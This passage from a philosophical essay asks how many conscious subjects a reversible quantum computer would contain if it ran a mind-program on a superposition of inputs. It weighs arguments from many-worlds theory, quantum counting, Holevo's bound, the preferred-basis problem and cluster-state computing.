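Wallace's argument for two observers relied on decoherence to keep the two patterns apart, and the closed machine has none. But the program's design partly replaces it. A program written for an ordinary computer and then made reversible only ever turns one string of bits into another. While it runs, the input qubits keep a record of which question each component contains, so components with different questions cannot interfere. However long the program runs, they stay separate until the engineer mixes them.

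In *An introduction to many worlds in quantum computation*, the physicist Clare Hewitt-Horsman (2008) extends the many-worlds interpretation in roughly this way. She notes that if decoherence defines the worlds, a quantum computation happens in one world and the interpretation adds little to our understanding of it. She therefore proposes recognising "computational worlds" inside a coherent state wherever describing them is useful, even if they last for less than a single operation. In an algorithm like the one above, they exist from the first Hadamard gates until a later set of gates makes them interfere. She admits that this departs from the standard view, and suggests in a footnote that it may be better to keep the word "world" for what exists after decoherence.

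A world that lasts for less than one operation is no home for a mind, since even a short thought takes a great many operations. The components of the closed machine last much longer than that. So a functionalist who accepts Hewitt-Horsman's extension has a good reason to count 2ⁿ subjects, and one who insists on decoherence does not. The dispute is then about what makes a pattern real enough to have experiences. (Counting 2ⁿ subjects also assumes that the computational basis is the right way to divide the state.)

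### When a long sum describes one thing

In the linearity argument, the number of subjects has to be the number of different states of the program, which can be smaller than the number of terms in the superposition. Suppose the twenty qubits are in superposition next to a mind-program that never reads them. The state is (1/√2^20) Σₓ |x⟩|R⟩, which has 1,048,576 terms, but the program is in the same state R in all of them. It would be odd to say that qubits the program never reads had produced a million minds. If the program reads only the first ten qubits, its memory can be in 1,024 different states, and the argument should give 1,024 subjects. If it reads all twenty one by one, the count starts at 1 and doubles with each reading, reaching 1,048,576 only at the twentieth.

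In *A quantum computer only needs one universe* (2002), the physicist Andrew Steane uses a row of n compass needles to show how misleading the notation can be. A needle pointing north stands for 0 and one pointing east stands for 1. If every needle points northeast, each needle's direction can be written as the sum of north and east. Multiplying out the n sums gives every string of n bits, as if the needles stored all the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, when in fact there are just n needles pointing northeast.

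His quantum example is the Gottesman–Knill theorem, which shows that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a large family of quantum circuits, including any circuit built only from Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates. On paper, the states of these circuits look as parallel as the state of the closed machine. This is a good reason to distrust how an equation looks, but the example doesn't apply directly to the mind-program, which would need gates outside that family to do general computing.

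Ordinary probability raises a similar problem. Suppose the engineer tosses twenty coins and runs the program on the result. Until she looks, she can describe the machine by a list of 1,048,576 possible final states, each with its probability. The rule for updating such a list is linear too, yet only one mind ran. *Definitive Proof of the Classical Multiverse!* (2025) jokes that parallel universes must explain how an ordinary computer draws samples from an enormous probability distribution in under a millisecond, since a brute-force calculation would have taken absurdly long. It then maintains, "quite seriously", that this is as good a demonstration of a classical multiverse as quantum computers are of a quantum one.

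The joke is a good objection to the argument that there are many subjects because the sum has many terms. But the terms of a superposition can interfere, unlike the possible results of a coin toss, so the result of a later measurement can depend on all of them together.

### One run on two questions

The smallest example of this uses two questions, numbered 0 and 1. The operator wants to know whether the program would give the same answer to both. She proceeds as follows:

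1. She puts one qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and runs the program, which answers question 0 in one component and question 1 in the other.
2. She applies a gate that reverses the sign of the amplitude wherever the answer is yes.
3. She runs the program backwards, which erases the answers and the memories.
4. She applies a second Hadamard gate to the qubit and measures it.

If the two answers agree, the gate in step 2 has reversed both signs or neither, and the qubit comes out 0, as it did in the two-Hadamard experiment. If they disagree, the gate has reversed only one sign. The qubit is then in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, apart from an overall sign that makes no difference, and the last gate turns this into |1⟩. After one run forwards and one backwards, she knows for certain whether the answers agree, but not what either answer was. On an ordinary computer she would have to run the program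 on both questions.

Deutsch's original version of this procedure works half the time and otherwise yields nothing. He imagined a program that takes a day to predict the next day's stock market, and an investment strategy that depends on two such predictions. One ordinary processor takes two days to run both, so the result always comes a day late. A quantum processor finishes in time on half the days, and the investor stays out of the market on the others. On a successful day, one processor has done two processor-days of work, and Deutsch asks, "Where was it computed?" His answer is that copies of the computer in other universes shared the task. He thought explaining such results placed "an intolerable strain" on every interpretation of quantum mechanics except Everett's.

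If he is right and the program is a mind, then two minds thought about two questions. At the very least, both components contributed to the result, because a machine that had processed only one question could not reliably determine whether the answers agreed.

### Counting a million answers

A more ambitious argument is that the machine's output can show that a million minds really ran. It uses quantum counting, an algorithm for finding how many inputs give a certain kind of answer. Suppose we ask how many of the 1,048,576 replies would be a yes. Unless the program's code allows some shortcut, an ordinary computer has to run the mind-program on every input to get the exact number. The quantum algorithm is supposed to need only about a thousand calls to the program, because 1,024 is the square root of 1,048,576. If it reports 254,368, the argument goes, we could not know that exactly that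 many minds said yes unless the machine had asked all of them. The second step is that if anything that behaves exactly like a conscious being is conscious, then anything that behaves exactly like a million conscious beings must contain a million of them.

The algorithm comes from *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* (Brassard, Mosca and colleagues, 2000). Let N be the number of inputs and t the number that give a yes. We can picture the superposition as an arrow in a plane, with all the "no" components along one axis and all the "yes" components along the other. The arrow starts at an angle θ from the "no" axis, where sin²θ = t/N. For t = 254,368, the angle is 29.5°.

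In each round, the operator runs the program, reverses the sign of the "yes" components, uncomputes the program and applies some further gates. This turns the arrow by 2θ, here 59°, so t can be calculated from its speed of rotation. To measure that speed, the operator adds a counter in a superposition of the numbers from 0 to M − 1, which determines how many rounds take effect. An inverse Fourier transform on the counter then converts the speed into a number y. She reads only the counter and estimates t as N sin²(πy/M).

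With probability at least 8/π², or about 81 per cent, the error is no larger than

2π√(t(N − t))/M + π²N/M²

For M = 1,000 this comes to 2,824 + 10, so a thousand calls give the count only to within about 2,800. With M = 1,024, the counter has only 1,024 possible readings. The two nearest the true count of 254,368 correspond to estimates of about 251,996 and 254,750, so no reading can give the exact count.

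An exact count takes a number of calls to the program proportional to √(t(N − t)), which is about 450,000 here. Brassard and colleagues prove that no quantum algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their own procedure makes 30 times that many calls, or about 13.5 million, which is thirteen times as many as running the program once on every input.

Random sampling does surprisingly well by comparison:

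| Method | Uses of the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer, every input | 1,048,576 runs | exact |
| Ordinary computer, random sample | about 26,000 runs | within 2,800, with probability 68% |
| Ordinary computer, larger random sample | about 44,000 runs | within 2,800, with probability 81% |
| Quantum counting | 1,000 calls | within about 2,800, with probability at least 81% |
| Exact quantum counting, as published | about 13.5 million calls | exact, with probability at least 67% |

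A pollster who samples 44,000 of the minds knows roughly how many of the million would say yes, although 96 per cent of them never ran. An estimate of that quality is therefore no evidence that they all ran. (Each quantum call also includes a forward and a backward run, so a thousand calls are two thousand runs.)

The quantum method still has an advantage. To halve the error, a pollster needs four times as many runs, while the quantum operator needs only about twice as many calls. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of the field, describes this as a quadratic speed-up. It lists amplitude estimation, the general method behind quantum counting, among the most widely used tools in quantum computing. But needing fewer runs than a pollster does not mean that the machine has run a million minds.

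### What survives of the counting argument

The argument is stronger when the answer being counted is rare. Forty input qubits can encode about a trillion questions. If the program would output yes for only ten of them, a random sample of a million would almost certainly contain none of the ten. With the published procedure, an exact quantum count would take about 200 million calls to the program and be right at least two times in three, and repeating it would make the result more certain. An ordinary computer that can use only the program's answers has to run it on essentially all trillion questions to get an exact count.

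If one more of those trillion answers were a yes, the correct result would be eleven, and the machine would probably report eleven. Every answer can therefore affect the output, which is not true of the pollster's estimate. This part of the argument gives a good reason to think that all the components are physically there in some sense, since all of them can affect what the operator reads.

Steane would warn against going further. He compares two ways of finding a name in an alphabetical list of N entries. One is to check every entry, and the other is to check the middle one, discard half the list and repeat. The first step of the second method rules out about as many names as N/2 steps of the first, but the searcher has looked at only one entry and inferred the rest from the alphabetical order. Steane concludes that we can't measure how much computing a machine has done by counting the steps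 another method would have needed. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody knows of anything about the mind-program's answers that corresponds to alphabetical order. But it refutes the general principle that learning something about every item in a list requires examining each one.

The premise about behaviour also fails because the counting machine doesn't behave like a million conscious beings. Each of those beings could be questioned about what it thought and why, but the machine produces only one reading of a counter, and by then the operator has uncomputed every memory that the program formed along the way. Even an exact copy of a population's answers could be stored in a lookup table, and few people would take a table to be conscious because its entries are right.

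The output is not evidence for a million minds over other large numbers. If every component of every call contains a subject, a thousand calls on a million inputs involve up to a billion separate episodes of thinking, but the counter would show the same result if no component contained one. The estimate of how many subjects there are comes from functionalism and linearity, and quantum counting adds only some evidence that the components are real.

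### How many universes a quantum computer needs

Physicists and philosophers have argued for decades about the related question of whether quantum computers are fast because they compute in many worlds. In *Many Worlds, the Cluster-state Quantum Computer* (2011), the philosopher Michael Cuffaro separates two claims. The quantum parallelism thesis is that the speed comes from one circuit evaluating a function on many inputs at once. The many-worlds explanation adds that these evaluations literally take place in different physical worlds. Cuffaro grants that this addition is attractive to anyone who accepts the thesis, because it explains where the evaluations happen. He rejects it, partly because it fits badly with a kind of quantum computer that works through a series of measurements.

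Steane rejects the thesis too. He thinks a quantum computer is fast because it does less work than an ordinary one, just as a good ordinary algorithm beats a bad one by not producing unneeded results. In the two-question example, the operator finds out whether the answers agree, and afterwards no record of either answer exists anywhere. If one did, the interference would fail, and the method with it. Steane concludes that entanglement lets the machine represent a relation between values without completely representing the values themselves. He answers Deutsch's question about where the computation happens with "in the region of spacetime occupied by the quantum computer". The physicist Christopher Fuchs, one of the founders of QBism, quoted this line with delight in a 2005 letter, later printed in *My Struggles with the Block Universe* (2014). He thought Deutsch's question showed little imagination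 beyond many worlds.

Applied to a mind-program, Steane's account suggests that the closed machine could represent a relation between two minds' answers without containing the two minds. This is hard to reconcile with the two-question procedure. Between steps 1 and 3, the machine's state contains both answers and both complete memories. The operator never reads them, but the gate in step 2 acts on the answers. Steane accepts that the terms develop independently but replies that this doesn't give any of them a separate existence.

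He has several further arguments for a single process:

- If the machine really did 2ⁿ computations and most of them had to be right, it should be sensitive to errors of about one part in 2ⁿ. In fact, with independent noise on the different qubits, the tolerable error shrinks only as a power of n. Steane considers this point strong enough to settle the matter by itself.
- A million independent workers should be able to search a million boxes in the time it takes to open one. The best quantum search, Grover's algorithm, needs about 800 calls to find a single marked item among 1,048,576. Steane's explanation is that the components are not free to act separately, because the evolution as a whole must be unitary.
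- An electrical signal in a linear circuit is a sum of independent pure frequencies, much like the motion of Valentini's vibrating string, and nobody learns anything by putting the frequencies in parallel universes.

Hewitt-Horsman answers the point about errors by saying that a fault acts on all the computational worlds at once and in the same way, as expected if they share the same qubits. This seems right, because the linearity argument does not assume that the million programs run on separate chips, where they would fail separately. A similar reply applies to the search. The programs all run, but a worker who finds the marked item has a weight of about one in a million and cannot tell the operator, so most of the 800 calls are used to raise that weight.

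In reply to the comparison with frequencies, she says that people do sometimes treat the parts of a signal as real. She borrows the example of a telephone company that combines many long-distance calls into one wave, bounces it off a satellite and separates the calls at the other end. The same wave could be split into other parts that mean nothing. The useful parts are real conversations, because describing them explains what the people on the line say next. The components of the closed machine each contain a working program, which makes them more like the calls than like pure frequencies.

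Hewitt-Horsman agrees with Steane, however, about the source of the speed. She writes that "quantum computing is not parallel classical computing" and attributes the advantage to the existence of the full quantum state, with computational worlds playing no basic part. The philosopher Armond Duwell reaches a similar conclusion in *The many-worlds interpretation and quantum computation*. Using a toy algorithm, he argues that many-worlds theorists explain the speed by treating the state as real, and that the histories of the individual worlds add nothing to the explanation. Anyone else who treats the state as real can then explain the speed equally well. For instance, a pilot-wave theorist can say that the whole wave takes part in the interference while the particles are in one component.

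Deutsch's argument for Everett is therefore weaker than it looked in 1985. A fast quantum computer may be a reason to treat the quantum state as real, but it isn't a reason to prefer many worlds to other theories that do so. The computer's speed is also little evidence of how many subjects it contains. Even if the components' separate histories don't explain the speed, they might still contain minds, just as a telephone line carries real conversations that don't explain how fast the signal travels.

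### Holevo's bound and minds nobody can read

Describing the state of n qubits can take 2ⁿ amplitudes. These amplitudes affect the probabilities of measurement results, but nobody can read them off one by one. Holevo's theorem, proved in 1973, shows that if one person encodes a message in n qubits and gives them to another, no measurement on those qubits can yield more than n bits of the message.

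Suppose the operator of the closed machine keeps the answers and uncomputes everything else that the program remembers. The questions and answers then occupy 21 qubits. A complete list of the answers is 1,048,576 bits long, but she can get at most 21 bits out of her qubits. If she measures whether each qubit is 0 or 1, she gets one random question and its answer, and can no longer recover the other answers. Each new run also gives a random question, so collecting the whole list this way would take about 15 million runs on average. Asking the questions in order on a laptop would be more efficient. Deutsch acknowledged this limitation, writing that at most one of the results is accessible in each universe.

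The same limit applies to the memories. If the program's memory takes up S qubits, the whole machine has about S + 21 qubits and can yield at most that many bits. That is only enough to read out one mind, its question and its answer, however many terms are in the sum.

Steane infers from Holevo's theorem that a quantum computer "does not constitute many classical information processors". This is true if a processor must be something whose results an outsider can collect, but the open machine suggests that a subject need not meet that condition. After an operator sees the program print a 0, she can't in practice read the memory of the program that printed a 1, whatever equipment she has. By Wallace's argument, that program is still an observer on the many-worlds interpretation. If a mind had to be readable from one's own branch, no other branch would contain minds.

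Hewitt-Horsman adds that the amount of output is a poor guide to the amount of work. "Does 1 + 1 = 2?" and "Is every even number greater than 2 the sum of two primes?" both have one-bit answers, but mathematicians have worked on the second for centuries. Similarly, a mind that thinks for an hour and then says yes outputs only one bit.

Hewitt-Horsman also describes how someone could read the intermediate results without spoiling the algorithm. Halfway through a computation, an experimenter measures the value of f. There are now many versions of the experimenter, each seeing one value. Normally decoherence would make this permanent. But if a shield kept any information from leaking out of the laboratory, an operator outside could in principle bring the versions back together and finish the computation. Each value would have been read and recorded inside the laboratory, though nobody outside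 could ever collect the records. Hewitt-Horsman adds that a computer can replace the experimenter if a person is too complicated, and our mind-program could fill that role. Holevo's theorem limits only what the outside operator can learn, not what the versions inside know.

The bound does rule out confirming the number of subjects by observation. The operator can test for interference, which shows that the components exist. She can also stop the run after an hour, read the input qubits and talk to a mind that remembers thinking about one question for the whole hour. She can't do both in the same run, and she can't talk to two of the minds.

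That conversation is awkward for anyone who accepts many worlds and functionalism but denies that the closed machine held many subjects. Reading the input qubits opens the machine and produces a million branches, each with an operator talking to a different mind. By Wallace's argument, all those minds are real, and each remembers the past hour in detail. If there were no such subjects during the run, each mind remembers an hour that nobody experienced. Someone who thinks consciousness requires irreversible records can accept this, but a functionalist who requires only the right pattern of causes and effects has no obvious reason to, because that pattern was already complete in each component before anyone read the qubits.

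## Which way of dividing the quantum state gives the minds

Every count so far has divided the machine's state into definite strings of 0s and 1s. The mathematics allows many other divisions, and some of them suggest quite different minds. Even a single qubit can be divided in more than one way. A Hadamard gate turns |0⟩ into |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The state |+⟩ has two components when described in terms of 0 and 1, but only one in terms of + and −. The reverse is true of |0⟩, because |0⟩ = (|+⟩ + |−⟩)/√2. In *Many Worlds, the Cluster-state Quantum Computer*, Cuffaro points out that someone who equates components with worlds could therefore place the same qubit in one world or in two.

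Physicists call such a set of reference states a basis, and the question of which one to use is the preferred-basis problem. It also affects the closed machine. After the program has read its qubit, the state is

(|0⟩|M0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩)/√2 = (|+⟩|M₊⟩ + |−⟩|M₋⟩)/√2

where M₊ = (M0 + M1)/√2 and M₋ = (M0 − M1)/√2. To check this, multiply out the right-hand side. The terms |0⟩|M1⟩ and |1⟩|M0⟩ each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel and leave the left-hand side.

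Both expressions have two terms of equal weight, and both pair each state of the qubit with one state of the memory. If the left-hand side is a reason to believe in a mind that has read 0 and another that has read 1, the right-hand side looks like an equally good reason to believe in a mind in state M₊ and another in M₋. The same quantum state can be written in this form with infinitely many other pairs of memory states.

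In an earlier review, *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics*, Schlosshauer explains that if the weights differ, only one expansion matches perfectly distinguishable states of the qubit with perfectly distinguishable states of the memory. Using that expansion to identify the minds could remove the ambiguity, but it can pick the wrong states. Suppose |+⟩|M₊⟩ has a weight of 0.501 and |−⟩|M₋⟩ a weight of 0.499. The rule would select M₊ and M₋ as the minds, even though a test for the equal-weight state would accept this one 999,999 times in a million. It is hard to believe that who has experiences depends on so small a difference.

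### Different experiences and orthogonal states

In *Conscious observers clarify many worlds* (2009), the physicist Christoph Simon assumes that quantum states with different conscious experiences must be orthogonal. On this assumption, M0, M1, M₊ and M₋ cannot all be minds. He argues that different experiences go with different patterns of brain activity, and that a superposition of such patterns would decohere much faster than anyone could have an experience.

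The states M0 and M₊ are not orthogonal, since measuring one would give the result for the other half the time. So if M0 is the experience of having read 0, M₊ can't be a different experience. It can't be the same experience either, because it would then have to be orthogonal to M1, and it isn't. M₊ is therefore not the state of any single experience. Simon concludes that an observer in such a superposition is in two "worlds", with one experience in each.

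Brukner (2021), in *Qubits are not observers*, turns the same conflict into a theorem about two assumptions. The first is that whenever the joint state is a sum of matched pairs, the observer's state in each pair is knowledge of the system's state in that pair. The second is that states of knowledge about different things are orthogonal. Rewriting the joint state in terms of M₊ and M₋ shows that these can't both be true. Brukner thinks the sensible response is to give up the first and accept that only one basis describes what the observer knows. He also thinks the observer would still perceive a definite result, even when someone outside correctly describes her as being in a superposition of two perceptions.

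Brukner was criticizing relational quantum mechanics, in which any physical system can count as an observer. A reply, *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States* (2021), agrees that qubits are not observers in the ordinary sense, since they can't process information or make decisions. It adds that an outsider can't work out what is a fact for the observer from the joint state she assigns alone. On the relational view, then, the operator could not work out the number of minds from her equation in any basis.

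For a believer in many worlds, Simon's premise narrows the possible ways of dividing the state but doesn't select one. M₊ and M₋ are orthogonal, so someone who began by calling them the experiences could use the same premise to exclude M0 and M1. Simon starts from the brain's firing patterns, which is reasonable for brains, but half of his case for doing so rests on rapid decoherence, and the closed machine has none. The premise is also slightly too strict for physical objects. Schlosshauer notes in a review that the states of real pointers on measuring devices are never exactly orthogonal, although different bit strings in an ideal quantum computer are.

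### What a third record does

The ambiguity depends on there being only two systems, the qubit and the memory. Add a third that also records the result, such as a photon whose state is E0 or E1, and the state becomes (|0⟩|M0⟩|E0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩|E1⟩)/√2. If we rewrite this in terms of + and −, with E₊ and E₋ defined like M₊ and M₋, we get four terms instead of two:

½(|+⟩|M₊⟩|E₊⟩ + |−⟩|M₋⟩|E₊⟩ + |+⟩|M₋⟩|E₋⟩ + |−⟩|M₊⟩|E₋⟩)

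M₊ now occurs with both |+⟩ and |−⟩, so it no longer records anything about the qubit. M0 still occurs only with |0⟩. This is an example of the tridecompositional uniqueness theorem, which Schlosshauer's review sets out. A state of three systems can be written in at most one way as a sum in which each term matches one state of each system, if the states of two of the systems are linearly independent (none is a combination of the others) and no two states of the third are the same up to a numerical factor.

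The theorem's condition on the third system is weak. A photon whose two states overlap by 0.9 satisfies it, although 90 per cent of the interference remains. So the uniqueness appears all at once, even though decoherence builds up gradually. Someone who used the theorem to decide when there are two minds would have to say that one barely affected photon is enough to make two.

The third record can be inside the machine. *Is the Preferred Basis selected by the environment?* (2014) argues that an ordinary measurement already involves three parts, because the measured system has one property that the interaction preserves and another that carries the change to the apparatus. It concludes that these three parts fix the basis before the outside environment plays any role. A mind-program also keeps many internal records, such as the stored bit, a sentence it writes about the bit, and the resulting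 changes to its plans. If we treat the qubit, the stored bit and the sentence as three systems, the theorem picks out the components "read 0" and "read 1" even though no information has leaked out of the machine.

This is a much better answer than counting terms, but it is incomplete. *Uniqueness of a convex sum of products of projectors* stresses that such theorems apply only after someone has decided what the separate systems are, and Schlosshauer's review finds no general rule for dividing the world into systems. If the qubit and the memory were one system, their joint states could be recombined as freely as before. Even once the systems are chosen, the theorem only identifies the states that keep matching records, and we need a further reason to think that those states have the experiences.

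### Whether the gates choose

A functionalist can find that reason in what the program does. Its gates act on definite strings of 0s and 1s, so a component made of such strings goes through the program's steps, while other components might not.

It isn't enough to say that M0 and M1 develop independently. If the program turns M0 into M0′ and M1 into M1′, linearity also turns M₊ into (M0′ + M1′)/√2, with no contribution from M₋. The difference appears when the program uses what it has read. Suppose it copies the bit to a display. From M0 it displays 0, and from M1 it displays 1. From M₊ the result is

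(|M0⟩|display 0⟩ + |M1⟩|display 1⟩)/√2

and nothing ever displays a +. M₊ leads only to what M0 and M1 would lead to separately, so to a functionalist it looks like two states of mind described together.

An objector might point out that some circuits have a different program in the + and − description. In that description, the controlled-NOT gate that reads the qubit leaves the memory unchanged and flips the qubit if the memory is in |−⟩. This rule turns one definite string into another just as well as the usual rule does, although information now seems to flow from the memory to the qubit. If a circuit contained only these gates, they would give no reason to prefer either description.

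General computing also needs a gate such as the Toffoli gate, which flips a bit only if two other bits are both 1. This gate turns every string of 0s and 1s into a single string of 0s and 1s, but it turns |+⟩|+⟩|−⟩ into a superposition of four strings of + and −. So a program that thinks using Toffoli gates does not run step by step on definite strings of + and −. This is a good physical reason to prefer the computational basis.

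The argument still assumes the division into qubits. With enough freedom to relabel the machine's states, someone could find almost any computation in it, just as they could label a rock's vibrations so that they seem to run a program. Functionalists usually reply that a description counts only if its labels stay fixed and the states would respond correctly to other inputs. The hardware also gives a reason to divide the state into qubits, because each qubit is a separate object that the engineer can control, and each gate acts on only a few of them. A functionalist who accepts these restrictions can say that the machine realises one set of minds. Without them, functionalists would also have trouble counting the minds in a laptop.

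### Cuffaro's objections and Hewitt-Horsman's worlds

Hewitt-Horsman also divides the computer's state in the computational basis. The resulting worlds are short-lived, but she argues that even ordinary branches could in principle interfere again, so the two differ in this respect only by degree. The number of worlds may differ before and after the last Hadamard gates, and she thinks it makes no sense to ask which of the earlier worlds the computer had "really" been in.

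She writes that how we divide the state into worlds "is entirely up to us". That freedom does no harm if we want to understand an algorithm, but whether somebody is in pain can't be up to us. She also requires the worlds to be stable for long enough and to help explain something. These requirements are more useful here, and the mind-program's components meet both.

Cuffaro thinks choosing the computational basis is ad hoc. Decoherence is a physical process that explains why people experience a single definite world, but he says this choice explains nothing similar. In his view, it treats many computations as running only because one description makes it look that way. A defender could answer that the computation is also a physical process, and that it produces the computational worlds just as decoherence produces ordinary ones. Cuffaro suspects that this answer is circular, because the worlds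 were meant to explain the computation.

The circularity objection is much weaker when the question is about minds, because the components don't have to explain why the machine is fast. We know which gates the engineer installed, and we want to know whether they carry out the mind-program in each component. Whether carrying out the program is enough for experience is a question about functionalism, which also arises for a laptop.

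Cuffaro's stronger argument concerns cluster-state computers, which can run the same algorithms without using gates. The engineer entangles a large array of qubits and then measures them one after another. Each result is random by itself, but the results determine how she measures later qubits. To rotate the state of a single qubit, for example, she uses a row of five:

1. She measures the first qubit at a fixed angle.
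2. The first result determines the sign of the angle for the second qubit, and the second result does the same for the third.
3. The first and third results together determine the sign for the fourth.
4. The fifth qubit now holds the rotated state, apart from a correction that she can work out from the results.

The qubits in this process are measured in different bases, which depend on random results, and no step corresponds to answering every question at once. The measurements need not follow the order of the gates they replace, and the qubits that hold a gate's output are often among the first to be measured. Cuffaro therefore argues that the many parallel worlds can't be defined here. If so, anyone who finds such worlds in an ordinary quantum circuit must say that two machines running the same algorithm, perhaps on the same kind of qubits, differ in whether they contain worlds. Hewitt-Horsman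 concedes that computational worlds may not help to describe a cluster-state computer.

Converting the cluster-state computation into an ordinary circuit with all measurements left to the end would avoid the changing bases. Cuffaro replies that the conversion needs many more qubits and operations, and that a many-worlds description still wouldn't help someone working with the original machine.

Suppose the cluster-state machine has only one definite input. If the order of the measurements destroys the pattern of causes and effects that the mind depends on, the machine contains no mind even in this simple case. But we could conclude nothing from this about a circuit that does preserve the pattern, because, as with the lookup table, two devices can give the same answers although only one of them thinks. If the machine does contain a mind, we must have found some way of reading the program's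 states from the remaining qubits together with the earlier results. We could then use the same reading for a superposed input, and it would supply the division that Cuffaro says is missing. The cluster-state argument is therefore a good objection to many worlds as the explanation of quantum speed, but a weak objection to the claim that the closed machine contains several minds.

### A mind with simulated surroundings

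The closed machine could also contain its own environment. Suppose the engineer runs the mind-program in a simulated room with air and light. The program reads the qubit and says the result aloud. Simulated air carries the sound, and simulated light bounces off a moving face. The state is then (|0⟩|M0⟩|e0⟩ + |1⟩|M1⟩|e1⟩)/√2, where e0 and e1 are states of the simulated room. Nothing has left the machine, and the operator can still reverse the whole run.

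Decoherence can occur inside a closed system like this. Schlosshauer's review gives an exactly solvable model, introduced by the physicist Wojciech Zurek in 1982, in which a central two-state system interacts with N other two-state systems. Each of the surrounding systems changes one way if the central system is "up" and the opposite way if it is "down". If they start in equal superpositions and the interaction strengths vary at random, the square of the remaining interference averages 2^−N in the long run. With twenty surrounding systems, that average is about one in a million.

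The total state loses no coherence, and because the model is finite, interference eventually returns to the central system on its own. The time this takes grows roughly as N!, which is over 10^18 for N = 20. The operator of a quantum computer can avoid the wait by running the gates backwards.

Whether the two versions of the room are "effectively independent", and so count as branches, depends on what the observer is able to do. For a simulated physicist who can examine only part of her world, they are as independent as any branches could be. The operator can make them interfere whenever she likes, so for her they are components rather than branches.

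On the many-worlds interpretation, being inside a closed system can't disqualify the branches in the simulated room, because the whole universe is closed too, with nothing outside it for information to leak into. Every branch of the universe arises because some parts of it record what happens in others. If those count as branches, the simulated room has the same kind of structure on a much smaller scale. Unlike the universe, though, the room has an operator who can undo that structure.

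Wallace's argument therefore seems to apply inside the simulation for as long as it runs forward, because the room's own dynamics keep the two versions separate. The operator's ability to interfere doesn't change what happens in either version until she uses it. Someone who thinks consciousness requires irreversible records can still deny that there are two subjects, but the absence of an outside environment is not by itself a good reason to deny it.

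### Giving the whole superposition a role

Some writers connect consciousness with the superposition itself. The physicist Michael Mensky (2009), in *Quantum features of consciousness, computers and brain*, starts from the many-worlds idea that an observer perceives each classical alternative separately, and postulates that consciousness is this separation. He infers that when consciousness switches off, as in dreams or meditation, the separation disappears and the person has access to all the alternatives. He calls this "super-consciousness" and uses it to explain intuition, scientific insight and parapsychological phenomena.

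Mensky's main argument is that two simple postulates explain many mysterious phenomena. But the crucial step doesn't follow, because even if nothing separates the alternatives, there may be no one who perceives them all. Quantum mechanics is linear, so each alternative develops as it would alone, and an unconscious brain has no way to bring back information from the others. Mensky can say that super-consciousness is independent of the brain, but then quantum mechanics no longer supports his claim. He also restricts super-consciousness to living things. A quantum computer could model the idea, with the components of its superposition standing for the alternatives and the whole superposition for their unity, but on his view it would not have super-consciousness.

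Hartmut Neven of Google Quantum AI, the neuroscientist Christof Koch and colleagues make a more testable proposal in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (Neven, Zalcman et al., 2024). They suggest that a conscious moment occurs whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose had placed it at the collapse. They object that Penrose's view causes problems when several entangled qubits collapse together. If all the qubits have an experience, someone could use this to send signals faster than light. If only the first one measured does, people moving at different speeds can disagree about which qubit that was.

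Neven and colleagues say that a system only experiences definite states, so no subject experiences a whole superposition. As a superposition forms, the system follows many paths, each with its own sequence of conscious moments, so it may contain many minds. They use entanglement to explain why the parts of one experience belong together. In their account, if three qubits go from |000⟩ to an entangled superposition of |100⟩, |010⟩ and |001⟩, there is one experience, of one of these strings, with a probability given by its weight. If each qubit enters a superposition without becoming entangled, there are three separate experiences. A change from |000⟩ to |111⟩ involves no experience.

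The last of these examples raises a problem for the proposal when the program runs a mind. Given a definite question, each step of the program turns one string of bits into another, so the proposal seems to imply that the program experiences nothing, however intelligently it answers. That contradicts the assumption that it would be conscious on an ordinary computer. Given a superposed question, the Hadamard gates would produce one tiny experience per input qubit before the program started. The program's thinking would then apparently add no further experience, because within each component of the superposition, each step again only turns one string into another.

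The proposal must also solve the basis problem first. In the 0/1 basis, a Hadamard gate acting on |0⟩ creates a superposition, but in the +/− basis it turns a superposition into a single definite state. Neven and colleagues recognise this, and suggest either letting the interactions between subsystems determine the basis or using the one with the most integrated information. These rules may not agree. Entanglement is also a doubtful way to mark the limits of a subject, because it spreads to whatever the subject interacts with, which in the open machine would soon include surrounding objects.

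Their decisive experiment would connect a brain to a quantum processor and see whether the person reports richer experiences. For now they point to a study of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, in mice. Two isotopes whose nuclei have spin were about 30 per cent less potent than two whose nuclei have none. If that result holds up, it would be a reason to look for quantum effects in anaesthesia, but it would not show that forming a superposition produces an experience, let alone that it does so in a computer.

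The artist Libby Heaney, who has a doctorate in quantum information science, asks what a mind might be like if it never had classical records. Heaney (2026), in *What It Is Like To Be A Quantum Computer*, says explicitly that she is not claiming such machines are conscious. Her starting point is global neuronal workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. An ordinary computer could do this by sending copies. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, so Heaney replaces broadcasting with entanglement between one workspace qubit and n module qubits:

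(|0⟩|00…0⟩ + e^(iφ)|1⟩|11…1⟩)/√2

The relative phase φ is an angle that generalises the plus or minus sign between two components. No measurement on a single qubit reveals it, but the results of a suitable joint measurement on all the qubits average cos φ. The phase is therefore available only to the system as a whole. Heaney treats memory in the same way. In her account, the past survives as correlations that limit what can happen next, but the system has no record of it to retrieve and report, so she calls quantum memory "intrinsically non-narratable".

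This is the clearest description of what a subject belonging to the whole superposition might have instead of ordinary memories, but it gives no reason to think that such a subject exists. Workspace theory is about access to information, and Heaney notes that it says comparatively little about how experience feels. She also excludes classical records because she claims that decoherence can't happen in a closed quantum system, but Zurek's model shows that one part of a closed system can decohere another. And although no machine can copy an unknown quantum state, a controlled-NOT gate can copy a definite 0 or 1. In the |0⟩ component of her example, every module holds a 0. If the modules belonged to a mind-program, that component could contain an ordinary report of having read the 0.

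So the same state has two components that could describe their memories and a phase that neither could report. Someone who believes the whole state has its own subject must say whether that subject replaces the two ordinary ones or exists alongside them, making three. A functionalist has little reason to posit this extra subject, because while the mind-program runs, its gates do the same thing in each component whatever the value of φ, so nothing it thinks or says can depend on the phase until an operator makes the components interfere.

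## Deutsch's experiment: an observer whose observation is undone

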